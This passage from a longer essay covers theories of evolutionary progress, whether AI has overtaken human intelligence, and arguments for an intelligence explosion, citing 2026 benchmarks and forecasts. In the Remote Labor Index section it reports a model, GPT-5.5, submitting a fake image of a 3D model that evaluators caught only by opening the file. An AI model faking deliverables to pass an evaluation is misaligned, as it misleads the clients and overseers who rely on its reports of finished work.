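Even someone who accepts the definition has little reason to think the leading line must stay human. Huxley ruled out the other animals because of their lungs, limbs and body temperature, and none of these would limit a machine that people designed. But his test also requires independence, and a computer that depends on people for electricity and repairs has very little, however clever it is.

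### Teilhard's destination

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, went further and argued that evolution has a destination. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, he proposes that consciousness increases as matter becomes more complex. In his account, life spread over the Earth as a biosphere, and human thought then formed a further layer, the noosphere. He expects minds to draw closer together as the population grows and communication improves, until they converge on a final unity, the Omega Point, which he identifies with God. He calls humans the "axis and leading shoot" of this process.

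If Teilhard is right, evolution has an end point and a species that leads the way to it. The difficulty is the cause he proposed, an inner "radial" energy that draws matter towards greater complexity, which nobody has found a way to measure. Huxley admired Teilhard and wrote the introduction to the English translation, but his own account of progress needed only natural selection. He had written in 1942 that purpose in evolution is merely apparent, as much a product of blind forces as a stone falling to earth. Teilhard also defended *orthogenesis*, the theory that lineages evolve in a straight line because of some internal tendency. According to A Medley of Potpourri (2019), most biologists had given up this theory once they had combined genetics with natural selection.

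The economist Ted Chu holds a similar hope without the theology of Omega. According to *Ted Chu's Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (Zimmerman, 2014), he regards humans as a transitional species that ought to create "Cosmic Beings" far more intelligent than themselves. Chu is more careful than Teilhard about destiny. He concedes that people who promote such beings may be mistaken in thinking they are contributing to cosmic evolution, and he warns against calling the outcome preordained because totalitarian movements used such claims to justify terrible deeds.

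### Progress by which measure?

The American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson shared much of Huxley's outlook. Nyhart and Lidgard connect his popular book *The Meaning of Evolution* (1949) with the movement that Huxley called evolutionary humanism. But Simpson thought there were many kinds of progress and that a species could be ahead in one and behind in another.

Simpson considers measures including the total amount of life, the succession of dominant groups, the invasion of new environments, specialisation, control over the environment, structural complexity, and the range of things an animal can perceive and respond to. Each has increased in some lineages and decreased or stayed the same in others. Even for structural complexity, he remarks that it would take a brave anatomist to try to prove that a modern human is more complicated than an ostracoderm, one of the armoured jawless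 fish in Huxley's procession. He still concludes that humans rank highest overall, though not on every measure.

Which group of organisms leads depends on the measure. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimated that plants contain about 80 percent of the carbon in living things and bacteria about 13 percent, so plants lead by weight. Bacteria far outnumber plants and animals, and insects have the most named species.

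Simpson's list doesn't prove that all measures are equally good. Someone who cares about understanding the universe has a good reason to rank species by intelligence, and on that measure humans are first. But that reason comes from the person doing the ranking. Simpson wrote, "Evolution has no purpose; man must supply this for himself," in a passage AZ Quotes takes from the 1967 edition.

### A random walk beside a wall

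Life consisted of little but single cells for about three billion years, and it now includes elephants and people. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that this rise in complexity could happen without any push towards it, though he did not deny the rise. Beliefnet's *The Accidental Creationist* (2002), by a critic of his, notes that by 1996 Gould allowed that the most complex species may have tended to become more complex, which he had been unwilling to concede in 1989.

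Gould asks the reader to imagine a drunkard leaving a bar. The wall of the bar is on one side of the pavement and the gutter is thirty feet away on the other. The drunkard staggers five feet at a time, towards the wall or the gutter with equal probability, and if he hits the wall he stays there until a stagger takes him the other way. The chance of reaching the gutter in six straight staggers is only 1 in 64, and it takes 42 staggers on average, but he always ends up there because the wall stops him from escaping in the other direction.

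Gould says life began beside a similar wall. The first organisms had to be about as simple as a living thing can be, so life had almost no room to become simpler and plenty of room to become more complex.

A small model shows how this works for many lineages at once. The model starts with one lineage at level 0, the lowest possible complexity. In each round, every lineage splits in two, with one descendant moving up a level and the other moving down. A descendant that would fall below level 0 stays at level 0.

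| Round | Lineages | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 6 | 64 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

After six rounds, the most complex lineage has climbed from level 0 to level 6, and average complexity has risen from 0 to about 1.5. Yet the rule is not biased toward complexity, since it includes an equal step down for every step up. The lowest level is still the most crowded, and has grown from one lineage to twenty. *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (Gould, 1994) describes much the same pattern in bacteria, which were the most common form of life at the start and still are. Gould adds that one person's gut contains more *E. coli* cells than the number of people who have ever lived.

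*The "Drunkard's Walk" Theory of Complexity* criticises Gould for holding that organisms merely wander into complexity and that natural selection doesn't produce it. This is a little unfair, because Gould's view allows for selection to be at work in every lineage in the table, fitting each one to its surroundings. He argues that selection favours simplicity, as it does in many parasites, about as often as complexity, so the changes have no overall direction.

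The model shows that a drive is unnecessary, but one might still exist. Testing for it requires lineages that start well away from the wall and can evolve in either direction. Gould cites Arnold, Kelly and Parker (1995), who compared ancestors and descendants among 342 species of foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures with shells. New species were as likely to be smaller than their ancestors as larger, although the size of the largest species increased over time. Two early studies of complexity itself, one of mammal backbones and the other of the seams in ammonite shells, also found no bias towards greater complexity.

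Later evidence on size is less favourable to Gould. *Cope's rule in the evolution of marine animals* (Heim et al., 2015) found that the average volume of marine animals had increased about 150-fold since the Cambrian period, more than its model of random drift could explain. Size isn't complexity, but Gould used it as a test case, and the result suggests that some trends aren't just random drift, so each trait has to be tested separately.

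Gould's argument is a much stronger objection to Teilhard than to Huxley, who never claimed a general drive and measured progress only by its upper limit. Gould and Huxley agree that human-like minds were unlikely. Huxley thought evolution would not produce them again, and Gould thought most replays of life's history would not produce them at all. Gould says dinosaurs would probably still be dominant if an asteroid had not struck 65 million years ago.

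The creatures that have occupied the complex end of the range, such as trilobites, armoured fish, dinosaurs and humans, mostly did not descend from one another. A chart that lines them up misleadingly suggests a succession. If machines came next on the chart, that alone would not show that they were continuing what came before.

### Arms races

The biologist Richard Dawkins thought Gould had won the argument too easily by defining progress as a trend towards complexity or towards humans. In *Human chauvinism* (Dawkins, 1997), a review of *Full House*, he agrees that such a standard is self-centred, but proposes that a lineage makes progress when it accumulates features that together suit it better to its own way of life, as in the evolution of the eye. As Sterelny notes in *Dawkins Vs. Gould*, both men believed adaptations normally take a long series of small changes, and if each change improves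 on the last, the series has a direction.

Arms races keep such a series going. When crabs feed on snails, for example, snails with thicker shells survive more often, so shells thicken over the generations. Crabs with weak claws then go hungry, so claws become stronger, which again favours thicker shells. An unchanging climate would stop favouring improvements once the animals had adapted to it, but an enemy that is also evolving continues to favour them. Gould accepted this example. He cites the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij, who documented the strengthening of both claws and shells, and grants that such trends may be predictable locally once they have started.

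An arms race improves a species' equipment but not necessarily its success. A modern snail might easily withstand an ancient crab, yet be in as much danger from modern crabs as its ancestors were from ancient ones. The improvement is also specific to the contest. A thick shell doesn't protect against a new disease, and it makes no sense to ask whether snails are ahead of orchids. Arms races therefore produce many species that lead only in their own contests. Dawkins suggests that a few inventions, such as sex and multicellular bodies, opened up so many further possibilities that they counted as progress on a larger scale, but even these did not put one species ahead of all the others.

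### The main cause of change

None of this evidence suggests that evolution has a goal that one species could be closest to reaching. But one lineage can be the main cause of change on a planet, and that part of Huxley's comparison of humans to a managing director still holds.

Cyanobacteria, microbes that release oxygen as they use sunlight to make food, have already led evolution without brains or plans. Their oxygen had begun to build up in the air by about 2.4 billion years ago. It was poisonous to many of the organisms then alive, and animals later came to depend on it. Few lineages have had more effect on what could live on Earth.

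Humans have a good claim to leading evolution now. Bar-On and his colleagues estimate that people and their livestock together weigh more than twenty times as much as all wild mammals. People have also spread antibiotic-resistant bacteria, carried species between continents and warmed the climate. But microbes deep beneath the sea floor evolve largely unaffected by humans. Leading evolution in this sense also does not imply merit, since an asteroid once did so for a while.

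Machines could take over the leading role in evolution if their activities came to determine which species survived, what the climate was like and what got built. Whether this had happened would be a factual question that people could investigate. It would not make the machines higher beings or their arrival good, since purposes in life, as Huxley wrote in 1942, "are made, not found."

It might be hard to say when the role of leading evolution had passed from humans to AI. If a mining company sends robots to clear a forest, most people would say that the company destroyed it, even if no employee touched a tree. If the robots' software also chose the forest, and the company's managers approved the plan without reading it, it would be much less clear whether the company or the software destroyed the forest.

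## Is there a single point at which AI overtakes human intelligence, and has it been reached?

Anyone who says that AI will overtake human intelligence assumes that both can be measured on a single scale. Simpson found that a species could be ahead by one measure of evolutionary progress and behind by another, and the same is true of minds. Calculators have been better than people at arithmetic for decades, but nobody thinks they have overtaken human intelligence.

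### Can one line measure intelligence?

The idea of a single scale of intelligence comes partly from studies of people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. IQ tests rely on this pattern to sum up a person's abilities in one number.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, thinks no such number could rank different kinds of mind. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, he argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. He says there is no scientific evidence for any ranking of animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which a person could not do. Kelly compares the ladder of intelligence to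 the old ladder of evolution, which had fish near the bottom and humans at the top, although every living species has been evolving for equally long.

But some comparisons still make sense even if intelligence has many dimensions. An adult is smarter than a newborn by almost any measure, so nobody has to decide which measure matters most. AI could be ahead of people in the same way if it did at least as well at every task. Kelly thinks this won't happen because every design involves trade-offs, and a mind that does a bit of everything will lose to specialised minds at each task. He points out that two hundred years after the Industrial Revolution, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task.

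Kelly's argument about trade-offs looks weaker now than when he made it in 2017. General-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude now write software, design products and prove theorems. A successor also would not have to be a single machine, just as horses lost their work to trains, lorries and tractors, none of which can do everything a horse can.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a more careful objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They accept that general intelligence, the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, comes in degrees, but they see no principled way to combine all those goals and environments into one score. One method might give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally plausible method a very different score.

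A simple example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose an AI system is three times as good as a skilled person at mathematics and half as good at design. If mathematics counts for a fraction *w* of the total, the system's score relative to the person is

3*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*)

This is greater than 1 whenever *w* is greater than 0.2. So even if two people agree about everything the system can do, one who gives mathematics a quarter of the weight will say that AI has overtaken the person, and one who gives it a tenth will say that it hasn't.

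Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things, worse than people at others, and prone to errors that few people would make. Neither a silly mistake nor a high IQ score is therefore enough to tell whether a system has general intelligence. They also call the human standard anthropocentric, and ask why apes shouldn't be the standard instead. That is a fair objection to using humans as the measure of intelligence in general, but it matters less for the question of succession, because a successor would have to take over what humans do now.

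Genewein and colleagues defend the idea of a continuum, with the Legg-Hutter score as their guide. The score of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum covers every computable task *μ*. *V* is the agent's expected reward on that task, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A task that takes 10 more bits to describe than another counts about a thousandth as much.

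The formula shows that very different kinds of minds could in principle share one scale, but not that this scale is the right one. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, so a different language would weight the tasks differently. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program, so nobody can calculate a real system's exact score. Genewein and colleagues, like Chilson and Schwitzgebel, think a real system's abilities may be uneven. The two groups disagree mainly about whether an overall score for such a system would mean anything.

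### Average people, experts and organisations

Even for a single task, the date at which AI overtakes humans depends on which humans it is compared with. In 1967 the chess program Mac Hack beat an amateur in a tournament game. Thirty years later, IBM's Deep Blue became the first computer to win a match against a reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov.

On some tasks, organisations can do even more than the best individual. No individual could design, test and build an airliner. But in 1999 Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their chess moves. Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with a large group of experts, and they allow for both cases by letting the group rely on its best member or on a team of the ideal size.

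Their bar for AGI is far lower: the median person. A system that matched human experts across a broad range of tasks, without exceeding them, would fall between AGI and superintelligence. They also consider a stricter definition, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it would make virtually no difference to its performance. They reject this partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would be obsolete, when people would still be needed to get results that people find worthwhile. Bostrom's "strong superintelligence" is also more demanding, since it must vastly exceed the combined intellectual ability of all humanity.

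Which level matters depends on the question. A company thinking of replacing an accountant wants to know whether AI is as good as that accountant. But humans came to dominate the Earth by working together. A machine only as clever as one person could not match a government, but millions of copies of it might.

### What AI could do by December 2026

AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a particular function equals zero, which affects how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November. That August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had described a failed attempt by Claude that led to progress on a related problem.

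The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the proof was correct a day after its release. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several checking programs had accepted it.

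People could confirm the proof before anyone fully understood it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Claude's attempts at a version that people could read came to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge's expertise played a major role in repeated attempts with Claude, though he says the AI left him behind. Human guidance mattered less for the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, almost all of which came from a simple prompt to a model. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes how an internal OpenAI model solved another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in September, this one about the equations for the flow of fluids.

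These results put AI, at least with expert help, ahead of the best mathematicians on some very hard problems. They measure the ability to solve a problem that someone has already stated precisely, in a field where a computer can check the answer.

Most paid work is different. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and had a median price of $200. An agent receives the same instructions and files as the professional did, and human evaluators compare the two pieces of work. The agent's *automation rate* is the percentage of projects on which its work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

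The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. The record then rose to 4.17 percent, and to 16.1 percent by July 2026, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Better models explain only part of the rise. In the July tests, one agent did the work while a second inspected it like a demanding client and sent it back for changes. The leading model, Claude Fable 5, had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. 新智元 describes how another model, GPT-5.5, submitted a fake image of a 3D model, which evaluators could detect only by opening the 3D model itself. AI judges overrated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold, so people still have to do the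 judging.

A score of 41.3 percent means the best agent still falls short on most projects. But the standard is high, because each project compares the agent's work with that of someone who does it for a living. An architect who attempted all 240 projects would probably do badly at animation and audio production. The agent may therefore do much better than the average person but still worse than freelancers as a group. Even a perfect score wouldn't mean AI could do every remote job, since Mazeika and colleagues left out work whose results take time to appear and projects that required interaction with people.

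AI did less well in a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its general index of AI capabilities. That index combines scores from many tests, which is a reasonable way to compare models because those that do well on one test often do well on others. It is much less clear where a person belongs on such an index, because people have different strengths and weaknesses from models.

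Leading models also differ widely in how often they guess when they lack the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and, for those a model fails to answer correctly, calculates how often it gave a wrong answer instead of "I don't know." The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) put this rate at 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) put it at 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

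A model that declined every question would score a perfect zero, so this rate doesn't measure knowledge. It does show that the models' ranking depends on the test. Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on the firm's overall index but guessed more often.

### Disagreement over the date

Some leaders of AI companies say the turning point is already here. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, Elon Musk said AI was already superhuman at many things and that "We are in the Singularity." Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, said much the same, while Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind, spoke more cautiously of standing in the "foothills" of the singularity.

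Musk is right that AI is superhuman at many things, but it could still be worse than people at most of the tasks that matter. The singularity, which Axios defines as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, is also different from the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence. Axios notes that humans still choose the goals of AI research, check the results and oversee the computers.

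Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, takes a similar view in remarks quoted in The News International's *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026). He argues that the main intellectual problems in most fields, including AI research, are easier than the Riemann hypothesis, so he expects AI to surpass top experts almost everywhere once it gets past practical obstacles such as slow experiments and a lack of data.

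Wang treats difficulty as a single scale, so that anyone who can do the hardest tasks must also be able to do the easier ones. But a brilliant mathematician can be hopeless at running a business, and the freelance projects suggest that AI's abilities are uneven too. Wang's argument is more convincing for AI research, because much of that work is writing programs that a computer can run and score.

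Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder and one of the two namesakes of the Legg-Hutter score, has made a forecast about a lower bar, "Minimal AGI", which he defines as a system that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. In November 2026 he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at more than 50 percent, provisionally 65 percent, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

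Hassabis has a stricter standard, requiring AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities. He still expects it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). One test he proposes is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hardly anyone alive in 1911 could have passed this test. It requires coming up with a new theory, whereas mathematicians had known since 1859 exactly what they wanted to prove about the Riemann hypothesis.

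The test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1912 than today's models learn from, so a system might fail because it had too little training text. The two forecasts are also strikingly close together. If both men are right, AI could go from the level of an ordinary person to something like Einstein's within a couple of years, while the comparable step in chess took thirty years.

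The US government's use of the term "super intelligence" doesn't help to settle when AI overtakes human intelligence. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in official documents, according to *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order* (Constantin, 2026). The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition. Until there is one, the new term covers whatever US law already defined as AI, including software that recommends films.

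### A point or a period?

Some abilities have an exact crossover date, such as chess, where Deep Blue won its match against Kasparov on 11 May 1997. Intelligence as a whole has no such date, because people would first have to agree on which tasks to include, how much each one counts and which humans to use for comparison. The crossover is better understood as an uneven period, which has begun in mathematics but is far from over in freelance work.

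The period could still be short. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 16.1 to 41.3 percent in about four months. Genewein and colleagues think that if progress keeps accelerating, society may face a series of transformative changes instead of the single step people often imagine AGI as.

The order in which AI gains abilities may matter more than when it has all of them. Biologists who study evolvable AI, for instance, consider the ability to evolve a more critical threshold than human-level intelligence. Skill at AI research could also matter more than most other skills. An AI that was better than people at this research but still worse at designing kitchens could work on its own weaknesses.

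## Would progress speed up abruptly once AI is smarter than people?

An AI that is good at AI research could help build a better AI, which might be even better at research. The statistician I. J. Good argued that this loop would lead to an intelligence explosion. If he was right, progress would speed up abruptly once AI became smarter than people.

### Good's argument

Good (1962) already had the main idea. He thought the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, since the human form had taken only about a million years to evolve. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with the potential of the baby Newton only slightly more again. People could educate this machine, teach it about its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

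In 1965 he turned this into an argument with four steps:

1. An *ultraintelligent machine* far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

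Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Many writers leave out this condition, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote it in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. According to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

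That forecast was wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on a date. The first two steps are hard to dispute, because a machine counts as ultraintelligent only if it beats people at everything intellectual, including design. But an explosion doesn't necessarily follow from machines improving machines. A machine might take ten years to design a successor that is 1 percent better, and that successor might take twenty years to make the next 1 percent improvement.

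### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument more carefully. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives it three premises:

1. *Equivalence.* People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. *Extension.* Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. *Amplification.* Soon after that there will be AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

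He uses "soon" to mean within decades. Each premise also assumes that nothing stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. For example, a nuclear war could stop them, or they could decide not to.

Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Parents create human-level intelligence by having children, but getting better at this wouldn't make the children cleverer. Developers of a machine-learning system can usually improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer, so Chalmers thinks they could soon go past the human level.

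The third premise relies on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that any gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in skill at designing intelligent systems. He calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument. If each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th generation after the first will be more than a hundred times as intelligent. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain will never exceed about 21 percent, even though every machine builds a better one.

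Chalmers also considers whether intelligence has an upper limit, and whether more intelligent systems are always better designers. But his argument needs only some ability, such as programming, that lets a machine build systems with more of the same ability. It does not need general intelligence. Other abilities would then grow only if they were correlated with programming ability, which he finds more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. Since AI's abilities are uneven, an explosion in programming ability might barely improve its ability to settle a labour dispute, for example.

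### A simple growth model

The disagreement about the third premise is largely about one number. Suppose capability grows according to

d*I*/d*t* = *c* · *I*<sup>*p*</sup>

*I* is capability in human units, so *I* = 1 is the human level, and d*I*/d*t* is its increase per year. The constant *c* sets the initial speed, and *p* measures how strongly gains in capability speed up further gains. If *p* is 1, capability grows by a constant percentage each year, which fits the proportionality thesis if each generation takes the same time to build. If *p* is below 1, the percentage falls as capability rises. If *p* is 2, the percentage doubles whenever capability doubles.

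The table starts at the human level with *c* = 0.1 per year.

| | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability after 1 year | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Capability after 5 years | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| Time to reach 10 times human level | 43 years | 23 years | 9 years |
| Time to reach 100 times human level | 180 years | 46 years | 9.9 years |

With *p* = 2, the solution is *I* = 1/(1 − 0.1*t*), which becomes infinite at year 10. The first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. Chalmers describes a similar pattern, the "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. If computers double in speed for every two years that their designers work, and the designers are programs running on those computers, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

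No physical process could follow this curve to its end. Infinite capability would require infinite computation, and any computer has a limited supply of energy and material. Near year 10, each doubling would also have to happen in less time than a signal takes to cross a chip. Long before that, a shortage of something would slow the growth and bend the curve into an S shape. In a well-known example, a 1960 model of world population predicted an infinite number of people by 2026, whereas the actual population is a little over eight billion.

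Capability might still follow the curve for *p* = 2 until it reached a thousand times the human level, and only then level off. The formula's eventual failure would then hardly matter to people living through the change. Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits.

The table also shows that an explosion would be hard to recognise early, because the three curves differ by less than 1 percent after one year.

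### Will improvements get harder?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad thinks the case for an intelligence explosion is far too weak for such a strong claim. He notes that in one of Bostrom's models, intelligence takes 7.5 months to double but reaches a thousand times its starting level by month 17.9, just before becoming infinite at month 18. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years.

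Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He says the difference in their design ability was fairly small, but Turing helped create the computer while the average person created nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. This criticism is fair because the thesis has to hold for dozens of generations in a row.

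Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved less than one. Chipmakers kept to Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and they made up for it with far more money and researchers.

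Genewein and colleagues accept that research gets harder but reply that artificial researchers would be much easier to add than human ones. Raising and training a scientist takes decades, while a company can start another copy of a program whenever it has a free computer. They estimate that *effective compute*, the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. After little more than a year at that rate, a company could run eighteen times as many artificial researchers at the same cost.

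The growth model can include both sides of this argument. Suppose AI does all the research, so that research effort grows in proportion to *I*, while the effort needed for each further percentage gain grows in proportion to *I*<sup>*β*</sup>. Then

*p* = 2 − *β*

If research doesn't get harder, *β* is 0 and *p* is 2. If difficulty grows exactly as fast as capability, *p* is 1 and growth is still exponential. Growth is slower than exponential only if difficulty grows faster than capability; a *β* of 1.5, for example, gives a *p* of 0.5. Thorstad is right that even a small rise in difficulty adds up over many generations, but research effort would add up too. Nobody knows the value of *β* for AI research, and it could change.

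Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for a long explosion. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. AI could write code in seconds but still have to wait for people to mine the materials for new chips and build a factory. Genewein and colleagues agree that artificial researchers would have to wait for the results of large experiments, and that intelligence can't make a chemical reaction run as fast as software. These delays would stop growth from accelerating forever, but the change could still be very abrupt, since a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year.

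Hardware is also approaching physical limits. Thorstad reports that the best circuits use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them. But better algorithms can partly make up for these limits. Genewein and colleagues report that each year, algorithmic progress has cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to about a third of the previous year's amount.

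Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength.

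Elo is a logarithmic scale, which weakens the chess example. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Whether chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially depends on whether improvement is measured in rating or odds. Chalmers recognised this problem and noted that almost any measure on which his argument works can be rescaled so that the argument fails. It may be more useful to measure how much AI shortens work that people already know how to time, such as research projects.

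### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day, and that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development.

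A success rate of 46 percent covers only the tasks that people chose to hand over, so it isn't AI's share of the research. Somebody also has to find out which attempts failed. Even if agents did 46 percent of all the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.9 times as fast.

An outside estimate of the overall effect is similar. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

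They write for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and the estimate changed their minds. In November they all thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

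These forecasts have moved a lot. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved one median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group's forecasts hardly changed, and even its most bullish member gave only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. The November forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate, which has a wide range. Lifland and his co-authors published the forecast quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought errors were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

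The figures are good evidence that the loop Good described has started, but much weaker evidence that it will keep accelerating. If AI research doubled in speed and stayed there, ten years of progress would take five, which would be remarkable but not an explosion. An explosion requires the speed-up itself to keep growing. One method the group favoured in August assumes something like this. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates how many times faster AI makes software engineers, subtracts one, and extends the trend on the assumption that the remainder keeps doubling. A speed-up of 1.5 times would become 2, then 3, then 5. Sceptics such as Thorstad doubt that this growth will continue.

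### Routes and obstacles after human-level AI

Superintelligence could also arrive without an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways to it from AGI, which could all happen at once:

- *Scaling.* Developers use more computing power, more data and larger models.
- *New paradigms.* Researchers find methods that work very differently from today's, which makes this pathway the hardest to forecast.
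- *Groups of AI systems.* Many AGIs work together, as people do in a company or a market.
- *Recursive improvement.* AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

Only the last of these depends on Good's loop. Groups of AIs might be enough even if no single AI became much smarter than a person. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AI systems people can run might grow about 25-fold a year, so one human-level system could become more than 15,000 in three years. They leave open how many problems such a group could solve better than its members could alone.

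They divide recursive improvement into three kinds and compare each with a process in human evolution. AI can improve its own code and hardware designs, which they compare with genetic change. It can produce proofs, tools and other work that later systems learn from, as people learn from books. It can also divide work among specialists and use the time saved to develop new specialisms. Human genes changed slowly, but an AI system's code can change in an afternoon, so the first kind of improvement might matter much more for machines than it has for people.

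Genewein and colleagues also list seven frictions that could slow progress down, and something that might counter each one.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What could counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good new text runs short | Simulations and data that AI produces itself |
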